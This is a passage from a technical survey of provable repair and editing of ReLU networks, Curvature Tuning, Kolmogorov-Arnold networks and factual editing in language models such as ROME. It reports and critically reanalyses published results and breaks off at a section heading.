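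Fu and Li prove that the method can always find a patch for a faulty input, in time polynomial in the size of the network and the number of faulty regions. They also prove that if γ is large enough, the output does not change in regions that do not touch the repaired one, and regions that do touch it still meet the requirement if they met it before. The largest change in output is no bigger than that of any other ReLU network that is affine on the repaired region and satisfies the requirement there. In the two-unit example, all three other regions touch the repaired one, the smallest of them only at a corner, so the theorem guarantees only that their outputs stay between 0 and 2.

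Their claim that the repaired network always meets its specification needs a qualification. Tao, Nawas and colleagues point out in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) that two faulty inputs in one region may have requirements that no single affine patch can meet, and that the software then returns an incorrect network instead of reporting the conflict. When neighbouring regions have different requirements, the repaired network can also violate both on their shared boundary.

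### Exact locality and almost no reach

Fu and Li tested the method on an MNIST classifier with a test accuracy of 98.0%, repairing images that it had misclassified. The figures are test accuracies after each number of repairs:

| Method | 10 repairs | 50 repairs | 100 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REASSURE | 98.1% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Retraining with the original data | 98.1% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Provable repair of the first hidden layer | 97.8% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
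| Fine-tuning | 97.6% | 67.0% | 81.9% |

The repaired images came from the test set, so correcting 50 of its 10,000 images raises test accuracy by half a percentage point. Provable repair still lowered overall test accuracy by 1.3 points, from 98.0% to 96.7%, so it lost about 1.8 points on the rest of the test set.

The same arithmetic accounts for REASSURE's entire gain. Repairing 100 images adds exactly one percentage point, which matches the rise from 98.0% to 99.0%, and the gains after 10 and 50 repairs match as well. Fu and Li do not report reach in this test, but we can infer from the table that the patches fixed almost none of the classifier's roughly 100 other errors.

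Tao and colleagues measured reach directly and found the same thing. They repaired each of three MNIST networks on 100 foggy digits, then tested it on 9,000 other foggy digits. REASSURE's patches didn't improve results on the other foggy digits or worsen them on clean ones. A lookup table of the 100 corrected answers scored the same and took less than a second to build, while REASSURE took over four hours for the largest network.

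The partition probably explains this. A patch applies throughout its region and nowhere else, and in 784 dimensions the nearest boundary is usually very close to an image. Another foggy digit almost certainly lies in a different region, even if it looks similar. Fu and Li argue that a repair should extend to other faulty inputs in the same region, and theirs provably does, but a region may contain no other realistic images.

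Limiting a repair's effect to a small part of the input space is still useful, because even the smallest weight change that makes the repair can alter the function greatly. The REASSURE paper compares its method with an older one that searches for the smallest change to the output layer's weights that removes a set of planted "watermark" predictions. Removing 25 of them with the older method reduced an MNIST classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to 6.7%, while REASSURE removed them with no loss of accuracy.

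The added parameters are a more practical obstacle. Each patch needs a gate that checks the region's boundaries, and a region in a large network can have many boundaries. In a three-input collision-avoidance network, removing redundant boundaries left an average of 3.28 per region, and each patch added 66 parameters. Repairing all 87 faulty regions would add about 5,700 parameters to a network of roughly 3,000. When Tao and colleagues patched 500 regions of an MNIST network, the network grew from 150,210 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to classify one image.

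To limit the growth, Fu and Li can attach the patch to a hidden layer, treating that layer's outputs as the inputs to be repaired. They did this in an image classifier with ten ImageNet classes and about 60 million parameters, derived from AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The patches added 500,000 parameters on average, a thousandth of what patches at the input would have needed. Accuracy on validation images was 83.1% before any repair. After 50 repairs, it was 81.3% with the patches, 68.9% with provable repair and 66.9% with fine-tuning. Retraining kept accuracy at 82.1% but fixed only 96% of the faulty images.

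A patch on features is local in feature space but is not guaranteed to be local in input space. Two photographs that look different can have features in the same region, and the patch then changes the output for both. That could explain some of the 1.8 points lost. It could equally help the repair correct more inputs if the shared features reflect the cause of the mistake. Fu and Li mention this possibility but leave it to later work.

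### Repairs that keep the architecture

APRNN, a method from Tao and colleagues, edits the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones, without adding patches or a second copy of the weights. It requires every unit to have a chosen on/off state at each repaired input. This makes the output at those inputs linear in the edited parameters, so a linear programme can again find the smallest change.

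The boundaries may move under this method as long as they do not cross a repaired input. The earlier edit to unit A's bias would qualify, because A stays on at (0.9, 0.9), and the function remains continuous. The on/off states may also differ from the original ones. Suppose a network with one input must give at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3 and at most 0.5 at 3.5. No affine function can do this, because its value at 3 is the average of its values at 2.5 and 3.5, which is at most 0.45. If all three points start in one region, no edit to a decoupled network's value copy can repair it. APRNN can succeed with states that put the points in different regions.

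The test on foggy digits shows the difference that this freedom makes. The figures are in percentage points of accuracy, after 100 repairs:

| Network | Method | Lost on clean digits | Gained on other foggy digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, 100 units wide | APRNN | 1.3 | 31.5 |
| | Decoupled | 2.1 | 23.3 |
| Nine layers, 100 units wide | APRNN | 2.7 | 19.1 |
| | Decoupled | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| Nine layers, 200 units wide | APRNN | 1.4 | 24.7 |
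| | Decoupled | 3.9 | 6.6 |

Unlike REASSURE, both methods make repairs that carry over to other foggy digits, but they also introduce errors on clean digits. We should expect both effects from the first-order rule. Foggy digits presumably activate many of the same units, so an edit that corrects some of them shifts the outputs for others in a similar direction. Clean digits presumably activate some of those units too, so the edit also changes their outputs.

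APRNN also scales to much larger networks. It corrected ResNet152, which has 60 million parameters, on 50 foggy photographs, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.3 points. Accuracy on related images rose by 19 points, but these were the same 50 photographs with more or less fog, so they are a narrow test of whether the repair generalises.

To repair a whole polytope, APRNN edits the network so that each unit has the same on/off state at every corner. The polytope then lies inside a single linear region of the edited network, so if the network meets the requirement at the corners, it meets it throughout the polytope. APRNN doesn't have to list the original regions, because the edit in effect merges those that the polytope crossed. Tao and colleagues used this to repair an ACAS Xu network over all the inputs that its safety rules cover, which they divided into 27,600 simplices (the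 higher-dimensional version of triangles). The computation took 102 seconds, and the repaired network provably obeys all five rules that apply to it.

An aircraft network is a favourable case because it has only five inputs, and the number of corners of a box doubles with each dimension. Allowing 16 pixels of an MNIST image to vary independently gives 65,536 corners, and the repair took over three and a half hours. Allowing all 784 pixels to vary would give 2^784 corners.

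APRNN also works much less well without ReLU units. With GELU, the smooth unit common in transformers, making 100 repairs to a three-layer MNIST network lowered accuracy on clean digits by 42 points and raised it on foggy ones by only 14. With Hardswish, which is linear only for inputs below −3 or above 3, accuracy fell 25 points on clean digits and rose 25 on foggy ones. APRNN relies on the linear pieces of these functions, and moving units onto them may require large weight changes.

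### Guarantees for larger sets of inputs

Later work tries to cover a whole set of inputs without checking each of its corners or regions. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) bound the outputs over an input polytope in terms of the new weights. If the bounds meet the requirement, so does every output between them. They used this to make the predictions of image classifiers and BERT provably stable under small changes to the input. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a related technique, interval bounds, to correct discrimination between individuals over a set of inputs around each example. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, guarantees correct labels for a chosen set of images without altering the architecture.

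An edit can target the slope of the function as well as its value. With the on/off states fixed, the slope A[x] is a product of weight matrices, so it is linear in the weights of any one layer. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tao and Thakur, uses this to impose exact constraints on gradients. One experiment used gradient-based maps that show which areas of an image are behind a prediction. Tao and Thakur edited ResNet152 so that the maps for 1,000 noisy photographs closely matched those for the clean versions. The edit met every constraint, and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.4%. The guarantee covers only the inputs included in the constraints. Tao and Thakur also warn that someone could use the method to tamper with explanations, since it can make a map look right for reasons unrelated to how the network reaches its answer.

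Another strategy is to fix the known failures, use a verifier to find a new one, add it to the list and repeat. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this loop ends after finitely many rounds when the requirement is linear in the input and the inputs form a polytope, because the worst failure is then always at one of the polytope's finitely many corners. The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU networks, and the paper shows that the loop may never end for a more general class of problems.

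Some difficulty in finding repairs is probably unavoidable. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers whether changing at most k weights can make a network meet a linear requirement on every input in a given set. If the new weights come from a finite grid, the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, which contains NP and is probably larger. The paper conjectures that the problem is among the hardest in that class. Linear programmes avoid this difficulty by considering only some of the possible repairs, so they can miss one that exists.

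Testing an edit also has limits. Uddin and colleagues consider edits meant to remove a skill, which they define as a positive output on a given set of inputs. They prove that no deterministic procedure can certify the removal if it only queries the edited network at finitely many points. They prove this by placing a narrow tent-shaped function, made of three ReLUs, between the tested points, much like the spike between two training inputs. In a constructed example, the edited network passed tests at 40,401 points but kept the skill in a band 0.0006 wide.

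Such survivals also occurred without anyone planting them. Uddin and colleagues found them in three of 160 small trained networks with four or five inputs. In each of the three, an edit passed every test, but an exact solver still found an input where the skill remained. The surviving pockets filled less than 0.00015% of the input space. A random user would almost never find a pocket that small, but an attacker might.

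Their alternative is to prove, for every input in a region, that one skill has gone and another remains. The proofs also let them compare kinds of edit. Switching off units that feed only the unwanted skill's output provably has no effect on the other skill. Steering along the average difference between two groups of inputs, a common choice of direction, weakened the other skill. In a network with two inputs, they could enlarge the input region by 0.0996 and still prove that the other skill worked, but by only 0.0656 under strong steering.

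The largest network they certified was a two-layer transformer, 64 units wide. Its guarantees cover small continuous changes to the vectors that represent the input tokens. Replacing a single token moves those vectors about 324 times the certified distance.

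## Changing the splines themselves: activation smoothing and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

The repairs described so far change a network's weights or add a patch to its output. Another approach is to change the nonlinear functions that create the regions. Curvature Tuning leaves the weights of a trained ReLU network unchanged and rounds off the corners where its affine pieces meet. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks use adjustable splines instead of a fixed activation function, in the hope that learning something new will disturb less of what the network already computes.

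### Two ways to soften a ReLU

A ReLU unit with pre-activation u is a max-affine spline that picks the larger of u and 0. In *Curvature Tuning* (2025), Hu, Gamba and Balestriero treat this as two steps, choosing an affine piece and then evaluating it. Let t be the weight on the piece u, with 1 − t on the piece 0. An ordinary ReLU sets t to 1 when u is positive and to 0 when it is negative. To soften the choice, they pick the t that maximises

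β·t·u + (1 − β)·H(t), where H(t) = −t·ln t − (1 − t)·ln(1 − t).

H is the entropy, which is largest when the two pieces get equal weight. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(t/(1 − t)) = β·u/(1 − β), so t = σ(β·u/(1 − β)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The unit's output, t·u, is the Swish function.

The alternative is to soften the maximum itself, which gives the SoftPlus function:

(1 − β)·ln(1 + e^(u/(1 − β))).

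Both functions approach the ReLU as β approaches 1, but from opposite sides. These are their values at β = 0.9:

| u | ReLU | Swish | SoftPlus | Average of Swish and SoftPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.019 | 0.005 | −0.007 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.029 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.101 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.281 | 0.305 | 0.293 |

Swish is never above the ReLU, and SoftPlus is always above it. Each later layer sums many of these outputs, so in a deep network the small shifts accumulate and can move the decision boundary. Correcting this would require retraining the weights, which the method is meant to avoid, so Hu and colleagues average the two functions.

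The biases nearly cancel only when β is near 1. The area between SoftPlus and the ReLU over all values of u is π²(1 − β)²/6, and the area between Swish and the ReLU is that area divided by β². At β = 0.9 the areas are 0.016 and 0.020. At β = 0.5 they are 0.41 and 1.64, so the average of the two functions still has a clear downward bias, a little over a third as large as Swish's. Hu and colleagues searched only values of β between 0.7 and 1.

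At β = 0, Swish becomes u/2, so a network with only this activation between its affine layers is a single affine function. The half-and-half blend remains nonlinear at β = 0, where it equals u/4 + ½·ln(1 + e^u).

### What the smoothing theorem covers

Hu and colleagues prove that, for any β below 1, the new network is a smooth function of its input with bounded slope and curvature. Curvature here means the second derivatives of the output with respect to the input, not those of the loss with respect to the weights. A ReLU network bends only at the boundaries between its regions, and smoothing spreads each bend over a band. At the centre of the band, the blended unit's second derivative is 37 when β = 0.99 and 3.5 when β = 0.9. The bend gets wider and gentler as β falls, but for any β above 0 the unit's slope still goes from 0 far on one side to 1 far on the other.

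Changing the splines themselves can help when the boundary between classes is curved, for example if a circle separates two classes of two-dimensional inputs. A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of straight pieces, so it can match the circle only in the limit of infinitely many pieces. Fine-tuning the weights moves the pieces but leaves them straight, while smoothing the activation can curve them.

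In the two-unit network from the background, smoothing with β = 0.9 raises the output at (0.2, 0.4), where the two boundaries cross, from 0 to 0.069. The output at (0.9, 0.9) stays at 2.600. Curvature Tuning changes the output most along the boundaries and has no target input, so it is not an edit in the sense of correcting a chosen output. The theorem also does not guarantee that the changes are local.

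Rescaling also matters, because the smoothed unit no longer satisfies relu(10u) = 10·relu(u). If we rescale unit A by 10 before smoothing, its contribution on its own boundary is 0.0035 instead of 0.035. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore compute different functions after smoothing with the same β.

The theorem does not involve the training loss, so it implies nothing about flat minima. The spike network from the section on flat minima, with v = 1,000, fits its two training points exactly, with zero sharpness, and has a spike of height 500 between them. Replacing its ReLUs with the blend at β = 0.9 lowers the spike only to 351. It also changes the outputs at the training points from 0 to −3.9 and −2.6, because the last unit's output is no longer exactly zero there and v magnifies it. The example is extreme, but it rules out any general guarantee that smoothing preserves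 a good fit, let alone that it improves test error.

### Accuracy after smoothing

Hu and colleagues took image classifiers trained on ImageNet, replaced the ReLUs and froze the weights. They then trained a new linear classifier on top for each of 12 other datasets, including birds, aircraft and medical scans. They tried 31 values of β from 0.70 to 1.00, chose the best on validation images and measured its accuracy on separate test images.

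They also tested a trained version, in which each output neuron has its own β and its own mixture of Swish and SoftPlus, both set by gradient descent. For comparison, they fine-tuned the original networks with LoRA at rank 1, its smallest setting. Hu and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over the datasets and three runs:

| Network | No smoothing | One shared β | LoRA | Trained version |
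|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.96% | 75.34% | 73.64% | 78.26% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.24% | 76.92% | 78.68% | 81.31% |
| ResNet-152 | 76.52% | 76.55% | 80.42% | 81.34% |
| Swin-T | 41.64% | 42.16% | 49.75% | 45.11% |
| Swin-S | 40.52% | 40.56% | 50.48% | 44.94% |

Tuning a single β raises test accuracy by 1.4 points on the smallest ResNet and by almost nothing on the largest. About a third of the gain on ResNet-18 comes from one dataset, handwritten Arabic characters. With ResNet-50, test accuracy fell on five of the 12 datasets. Since β = 1 was among the options, those falls must come from values of β that scored higher on the validation images but lower on the test images.

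The trained version does much better. In their NeurIPS abstract, Hu and colleagues report relative improvements over the unsmoothed networks of 8.59% for ResNet-50 and 8.34% for ResNet-152, which correspond to gains of about five percentage points in average accuracy.

The trained version beat LoRA on the ResNets, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues did not tune LoRA's settings, and on ResNet-18 LoRA did slightly worse than leaving the network alone. On the bird dataset it lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 54.8%, which suggests a poor training setup for that network. The trained version used fewer parameters than LoRA in every case, for example 3,968 against 35,923 on ResNet-18.

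It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from smoothness. On most datasets the learned values of β clustered near 0 and 1, so training left some units close to ReLUs and changed others drastically, rather than smoothing every unit slightly. Hu and colleagues note that the way they constrain β during training may contribute to this. A useful control would be to give each neuron an adjustable scale but no smoothing.

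The Swin networks are vision transformers, and the max-affine theory doesn't cover their attention layers. Hu and colleagues replaced the usual GELU units with ReLUs and trained the networks from scratch on fewer than 10,000 images, which explains the low accuracies. LoRA clearly did better here, though it used at least 140 times as many trainable parameters.

### Robustness, and how β was chosen for it

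The robustness tests used attacks from RobustBench, a standard benchmark. Some attacks limit the change to each pixel, others limit the overall length of the change, and a further test uses ordinary corruptions such as noise. Each figure averages CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, before and after smoothing:

| Network | Per-pixel limit | Overall limit | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.21% → 9.61% | 33.78% → 34.18% | 54.22% → 54.33% |
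| ResNet-50 | 4.94% → 10.68% | 36.94% → 38.08% | 56.94% → 56.94% |
| ResNet-152 | 5.72% → 12.08% | 42.22% → 42.33% | 60.14% → 60.14% |

Unlike in the accuracy tests, Hu and colleagues chose β for each benchmark by its score on that benchmark, as they acknowledge. Because the search included β = 1, which leaves the network unchanged, smoothing could never score worse than the original network. Most of the gains in the last two columns are small enough that picking the best of 31 settings might produce them by chance.

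The gains under the per-pixel limit are too large for that explanation. On ImageNet, ResNet-152's robust accuracy rose from 0.30% to 13.53%, a relative gain of 4,410% because the starting value was tiny. The advertised improvement of 1,494% is the average of this gain and gains of 31% and 43% on the CIFAR datasets, so it depends almost entirely on the ImageNet result. Even after smoothing, ResNet-152 misclassified about 88% of the attacked images on average.

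Still, this is better evidence than the observations of region migration that bending in input space affects robustness, because the experiments changed only the activation and kept the weights fixed. They did not measure sharpness, so they are not evidence about flat minima.

### How Kolmogorov-Arnold networks work

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own adjustable function of one variable instead of multiplying by a weight, and the units only add. With inputs x1 to xd, one output of a layer is

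φ1(x1) + φ2(x2) + … + φd(xd).

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) are named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. The functions in the theorem can be too jagged to learn, so KANs use smoother ones and allow more layers.

Each φ is usually a base function plus a weighted sum of B-splines, which are small bumps placed along a grid. A B-spline of degree k is zero outside k + 1 neighbouring grid intervals. At degree 1 the bumps are tent-shaped, and a KAN built only from them is a piecewise affine network whose first-layer boundaries are parallel to the coordinate axes. Most KANs use cubic B-splines, which span four intervals and make the pieces polynomial instead of affine.

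Suppose a one-layer KAN has two inputs between 0 and 1, with grid intervals of length 0.1, and we raise the coefficient of the cubic B-spline centred at x1 = 0.5 by δ. The output rises by 0.67·δ at x1 = 0.5 and by 0.17·δ at 0.4 and 0.6, and does not change where x1 is below 0.3 or above 0.7. The change is the same for every value of x2, so the affected inputs form a strip that covers 40% of the square. A patch confined to one linear region instead depends on conditions that involve all the coordinates together.

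The base function's weight is even less local. The base function is typically nonzero almost everywhere, so changing its weight changes the output for nearly all inputs.

In deeper layers, the four intervals lie along a hidden coordinate. Suppose the first layer computes h = 4x(1 − x), which a cubic spline can reproduce exactly, and a second-layer B-spline is nonzero only for h between 0.36 and 0.84. Changing that B-spline's coefficient alters the output for x between 0.1 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.9, but not for x between 0.3 and 0.7. More layers can fold the input again and split the affected inputs into more separate intervals.

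### Why locality fades with more inputs

The first-order rule for weight edits gives a rough estimate of the side effects of correcting a one-layer KAN's output at x with the smallest possible change to its spline coefficients. Suppose the KAN has d coordinates, each evenly spread over 20 grid intervals. At any point, the cubic B-splines along one coordinate sum to 1, and their squares sum to about 0.48. So K(x, x) is about 0.48·d, while K(x, x′) for a random x′ averages about d/20. The average shift at another input is therefore about a tenth of the correction, whatever d is.

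The number of coordinates determines how that shift is distributed. With one coordinate, about two thirds of other inputs share no B-spline with x, so their outputs do not change. With ten independent coordinates, about 98% of inputs share at least one. A change that is local in each coordinate therefore slightly alters the output for almost all inputs, and a long series of such changes can add up.

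When Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced KANs in 2024, they tested forgetting in the favourable case, a function of one variable. The function had five bumps, and the training data covered one bump at a time. The KAN learned each new bump without losing the earlier ones, while an ordinary network forgot them. With a single input, an interval of the coordinate is also an interval of the input space, so training on later bumps barely changed the coefficients that mattered for the earlier ones.

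### Forgetting in higher dimensions

Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, tested whether the advantage survives on harder tasks. They define forgetting as the rise in an earlier task's loss after training on later ones. In theory, forgetting is zero if no connection is active on both tasks. Otherwise, it is at most proportional to the overlap, which is the length of the range over which the same connection is active for both. Zero overlap is hard to achieve with photographs, for example, because a pixel in the corner takes similar values in pictures of cats and lorries.

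They began with addition, training a KAN to add one to various numbers, then two, and so on up to five. With the numbers in binary, forgetting stayed below 0.000001. But all five tasks use the same rules for adding and carrying bits, so they conflicted little, and training on the first had already lowered the loss on the later ones.

The KAN did forget earlier tasks when trained on decimal addition. With a grid size of 10, the mean squared error on the first task rose by 0.68 after training on all five tasks, and the error on the fourth rose by 0.25. Doubling the grid size reduced these increases to 0.57 and 0.16, so a finer grid helped but removed only about a sixth of the forgetting on the first task. For each task at grid size 10, forgetting divided by the total overlap with later tasks was between 0.15 and 0.18, which supports the predicted link between forgetting and overlap.

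The image experiments used small transformers with KAN layers in place of the ordinary ones. The comparison network had ordinary layers plus elastic weight consolidation, a penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. After learning two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in turn, the KAN version still classified the first pair perfectly with up to eight images per task, while the ordinary version dropped to around 80%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger and more varied images, the ordinary version retained more. Deeper networks of both kinds forgot more.

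Rahman and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem that the expected overlap is of order r^(d1 + d2), where r is the radius of a connection's active range and d1 and d2 are the intrinsic dimensions of the data for the two tasks. They conclude that forgetting grows exponentially with dimension, but this follows only if r is greater than 1. With r = 0.5, raising the sum of the dimensions from 2 to 20 lowers the bound from 0.25 to about 0.000001.

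The supporting experiment does not settle the matter either. It defines dimension as the base-2 logarithm of the product of the number of pixels and the number of quantisation levels, which describes the image format more than the data. Forgetting grew with this number within each dataset but not across datasets, since the reported figures imply more forgetting on MNIST at dimension 14.6 than on Tiny-ImageNet at dimension 19. The sharing of B-splines between inputs seems a simpler reason to expect forgetting with many coordinates, although the calculation above covers only one layer.

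Other researchers have added protection against forgetting instead of relying on the splines alone. Rahman and colleagues describe WiseKAN, which gives each task its own subset of the parameters. *KAN-CL* (2026) penalises changes at each knot according to that knot's importance.

### Spline adapters for language models

Rahman and colleagues ran the test closest to model editing, using an adapter they call KAN-LoRA, which replaces LoRA's two thin matrices with KAN layers. They attached either KAN-LoRA or ordinary LoRA to the last two layers of the 2023 language model Llama 2, then taught it five batches of two to five facts in sequence. They used elastic weight consolidation with both adapters.

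The table gives the accuracy on earlier batches after the fifth batch, averaged here over the four batch sizes. CounterFact and ZsRE are standard collections of facts for editing experiments.

| Model and facts | KAN, rank 8 | Ordinary, rank 8 | KAN, rank 16 | Ordinary, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, CounterFact | 50.8% | 56.3% | 47.5% | 45.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, ZsRE | 58.3% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 35.5% |
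| 13 billion parameters, CounterFact | 52.8% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 41.0% |
| 13 billion parameters, ZsRE | 68.0% | 56.5% | 48.3% | 43.0% |
| Average | 57.4% | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.3% |

After five batches, KAN adapters outperformed ordinary ones in 13 of the 16 comparisons at rank 16, which is less consistent than Rahman and colleagues claim. Both kinds of adapter retained more at rank 8, where they were about level, so the KAN adapters' advantage appears at the rank that someone who cared about retention would avoid.

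The KAN adapter also had about nine times as many trainable parameters at rank 8, which makes it hard to attribute any lead to the splines. The splines were not very local either, because with a grid size of 5, a cubic B-spline in the middle of the grid would cover 80% of the range. Each accuracy figure is based on at most about 25 facts.

More importantly for editing, the experiment measured only whether earlier edits persisted, not their locality or reach. An adapter could score 100% and still damage the model's other knowledge.

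The more recent *KanAdapter* (2026) fine-tunes speech models to detect faked voices, first on a 2019 collection of recordings and then on a newer one. After the second round, the error rate on the 2019 test set was 0.86% with the KAN adapter and 7.19% with LoRA. The paper attributes this to "the localized support of rational basis functions", which it says confines each update to specific inputs. But a rational function is a ratio of polynomials, and changing one of its coefficients changes its value almost everywhere, so the older knowledge was not protected by the kind of locality that B-splines have. LoRA also had a higher error rate on the newer recordings, 20.11% against the KAN adapter's 6.75%, so at least part of its problem was failing to learn the new task well.

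## Edits to language models and the limits of the theory

The exact repairs in the previous sections work because the network is affine within each region. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are not piecewise affine, so those guarantees do not directly apply to them.

### Where piecewise affinity fails

Attention multiplies functions of the input. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector of each token (a word or part of a word). It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights. The layer then outputs the weighted average of those tokens' values. Even a single score is the product of a query and a key, so doubling every token's vector quadruples the score.

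Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, recover exact regions by studying the limit in which attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring key. If the keys are fixed, the queries that select a given key form one cell of a power diagram. Ordinary softmax attention is smooth, but its difference from this limit shrinks exponentially as a query moves away from the cell boundaries. With two keys, the lower-scoring one gets 27% of the weight when the scores differ by 1, 0.7% when they differ by 5 and 0.005% when they differ by 10. The limit is therefore a good approximation only when almost all the attention falls on one token.

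Transformers also normalise each token's vector, essentially dividing it by its length. In a feed-forward layer without biases, as in the Llama 2 and Mistral language models, this does not change which units are on, because dividing a unit's input by a positive number does not change its sign. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023) concludes that normalisation does not change the partition. But the function within each region becomes A·x/‖x‖, which stays the same when x doubles and so is not affine unless it is constant. If the layer has biases, the boundaries also curve, because a unit switches on or off where w·x + b·‖x‖ = 0.

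The activation functions are also a problem for the theory. GELU is smooth, so it creates no exact region boundaries. Many recent models use SwiGLU layers, in which each hidden unit outputs swish(g·x)·(u·x), where g and u are separate weight vectors. Balestriero and colleagues treat the smooth gate as a ReLU with probabilistic region membership, and call the resulting spline formula exact. This handles the smoothness but not the multiplication, because even with a ReLU gate, an active unit would output (g·x)·(u·x), which is quadratic in x.

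### What survives

Affine regions can still describe a single feed-forward layer fairly well. GELU differs from ReLU by 0.16 when the pre-activation is 1 or −1, but by only 0.004 when it is 3 or −3. If most pre-activations are that large in magnitude, a GELU layer is close to a single affine function around the current input.

The first-order rule for weight edits still holds, because it only requires the output to be differentiable in the weights. A feed-forward layer also still ends with a matrix multiplication, so the layer's own output is exactly linear in that matrix, whatever the activation function before it.

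In a SwiGLU layer, we can also multiply u by 10 and divide the unit's outgoing weights by 10 without changing the function. As in a ReLU network, this rescaling can change the sharpness of a language model while its behaviour stays the same.

### Region measurements in language models

Balestriero and colleagues summarised each layer's response to a text in seven numbers. Four are the average, minimum, maximum and spread, across tokens, of the share of gate units that are on. The other three are the minimum, average and spread of the tokens' distances to the nearest gate boundary. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32 layers, which gives 224 numbers per text.

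A linear classifier trained on these numbers separated toxic from harmless text with an AUC of 99.2%. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one.) The best of six existing detectors scored 82.1%, but the detectors were used off the shelf, while the new classifier was trained on the same mixture of sources as the test. When the harmless texts included clean Wikipedia comments, the new classifier scored 89.8%. The same numbers could also be used to identify a text's source, such as computer code or patents, almost perfectly, so the classifier may have reached 99.2% partly by recognising sources. The comparison did not include a classifier trained on the model's ordinary activations, so it doesn't show that regions add any information to those activations.

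In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed using regions to explain what a network has learned. Researchers often look for directions in activation space that correspond to concepts, but in a nonlinear network, lengthening an activation vector without changing its direction can switch later units on or off and change the prediction. Black and colleagues therefore suggested that groups of neighbouring regions, which apply similar affine functions, might be better units of meaning than directions.

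They clustered activations from GPT2-small, an early language model, and found that most clusters had one recognisable meaning. Some clusters in the later layers corresponded to DNA strings or to particular emotional states. Clustering the on/off patterns alone also gave meaningful groups, such as one of different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. But most of the directions they found with a standard factorisation method also had a single meaning, which weakens the case for replacing directions with regions.

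Their other tests used an image classifier. Boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This difference grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network. They also lengthened or shortened an activation vector, expecting the predicted class to change where boundaries were dense. The boundaries were densest about halfway to the origin, but the class often changed far from the origin, where there were few boundaries.

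Black and colleagues acknowledge that attention and smooth units complicate the proposal, and that they had no way to break a network's regions down into separately understandable features. Normalisation raises another objection, because a transformer that keeps rescaling its vectors can hardly rely on two regions having different meanings if they lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin. A layer without biases has no such pairs, because every region is a cone and rescaling a vector never takes it out of its region.

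Humayun and colleagues measured local complexity in the feed-forward layers of two small transformers. With GELU, the sign changes they count mark the points where units bend most, not true boundaries. In the first transformer, which learned modular addition, the count fell during grokking. For the second, trained on Shakespeare, they placed the frames around token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input characters. Local complexity again fell late in training while robustness improved. The attacks used to test robustness also moved the embeddings, generally to points that match no character, so the result does not establish robustness to altered text.

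None of these three studies edited a model, so they leave open whether regions predict an edit's side effects.

### Writing a fact into a feed-forward layer

The best-known factual editing methods change the last matrix of a feed-forward layer. Call the matrix W, its input the key k and its output the value W·k. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes the key k* that arises when the model reads the subject of a fact, such as a person's name. It then finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, and changes W so that W·k* = v*. Of all the changes that do this, it uses the one that disturbs the values of other keys least on average:

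ΔW = (v* − W·k*)·(C⁻¹·k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ·C⁻¹·k*),

where C is the average of k·kᵀ over keys from ordinary text. This is a column times a row, so the change has rank one. At another key k, the layer's output shifts by the correction v* − W·k* multiplied by

(k*ᵀ·C⁻¹·k) / (k*ᵀ·C⁻¹·k*).

If C is the identity matrix, this is the first-order rule applied to W.

Suppose ordinary text produces the keys (2, 0) and (0, 0.5) equally often, and the edited key is (1, 1). The table gives the shift at each ordinary key as a share of the correction:

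| Edit | Shift at (2, 0) | Shift at (0, 0.5) | Average squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change to W | 100% | 25% | 0.53 |
| ROME | 12% | 47% | 0.12 |

ROME makes most of the correction through the second coordinate, where ordinary keys are small. That protects the first key but nearly doubles the shift at the second. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a related explanation for side effects in real models. Hidden representations vary very little in some directions, so even a small, localised weight change can be large compared with the normal signal there. The paper also analyses how such distortions build up over successive edits.

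MEMIT, a 2023 extension of ROME, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts the update to directions orthogonal to the stored keys, which is meant to leave those keys' values unchanged.

### Success, rewording and repeated edits

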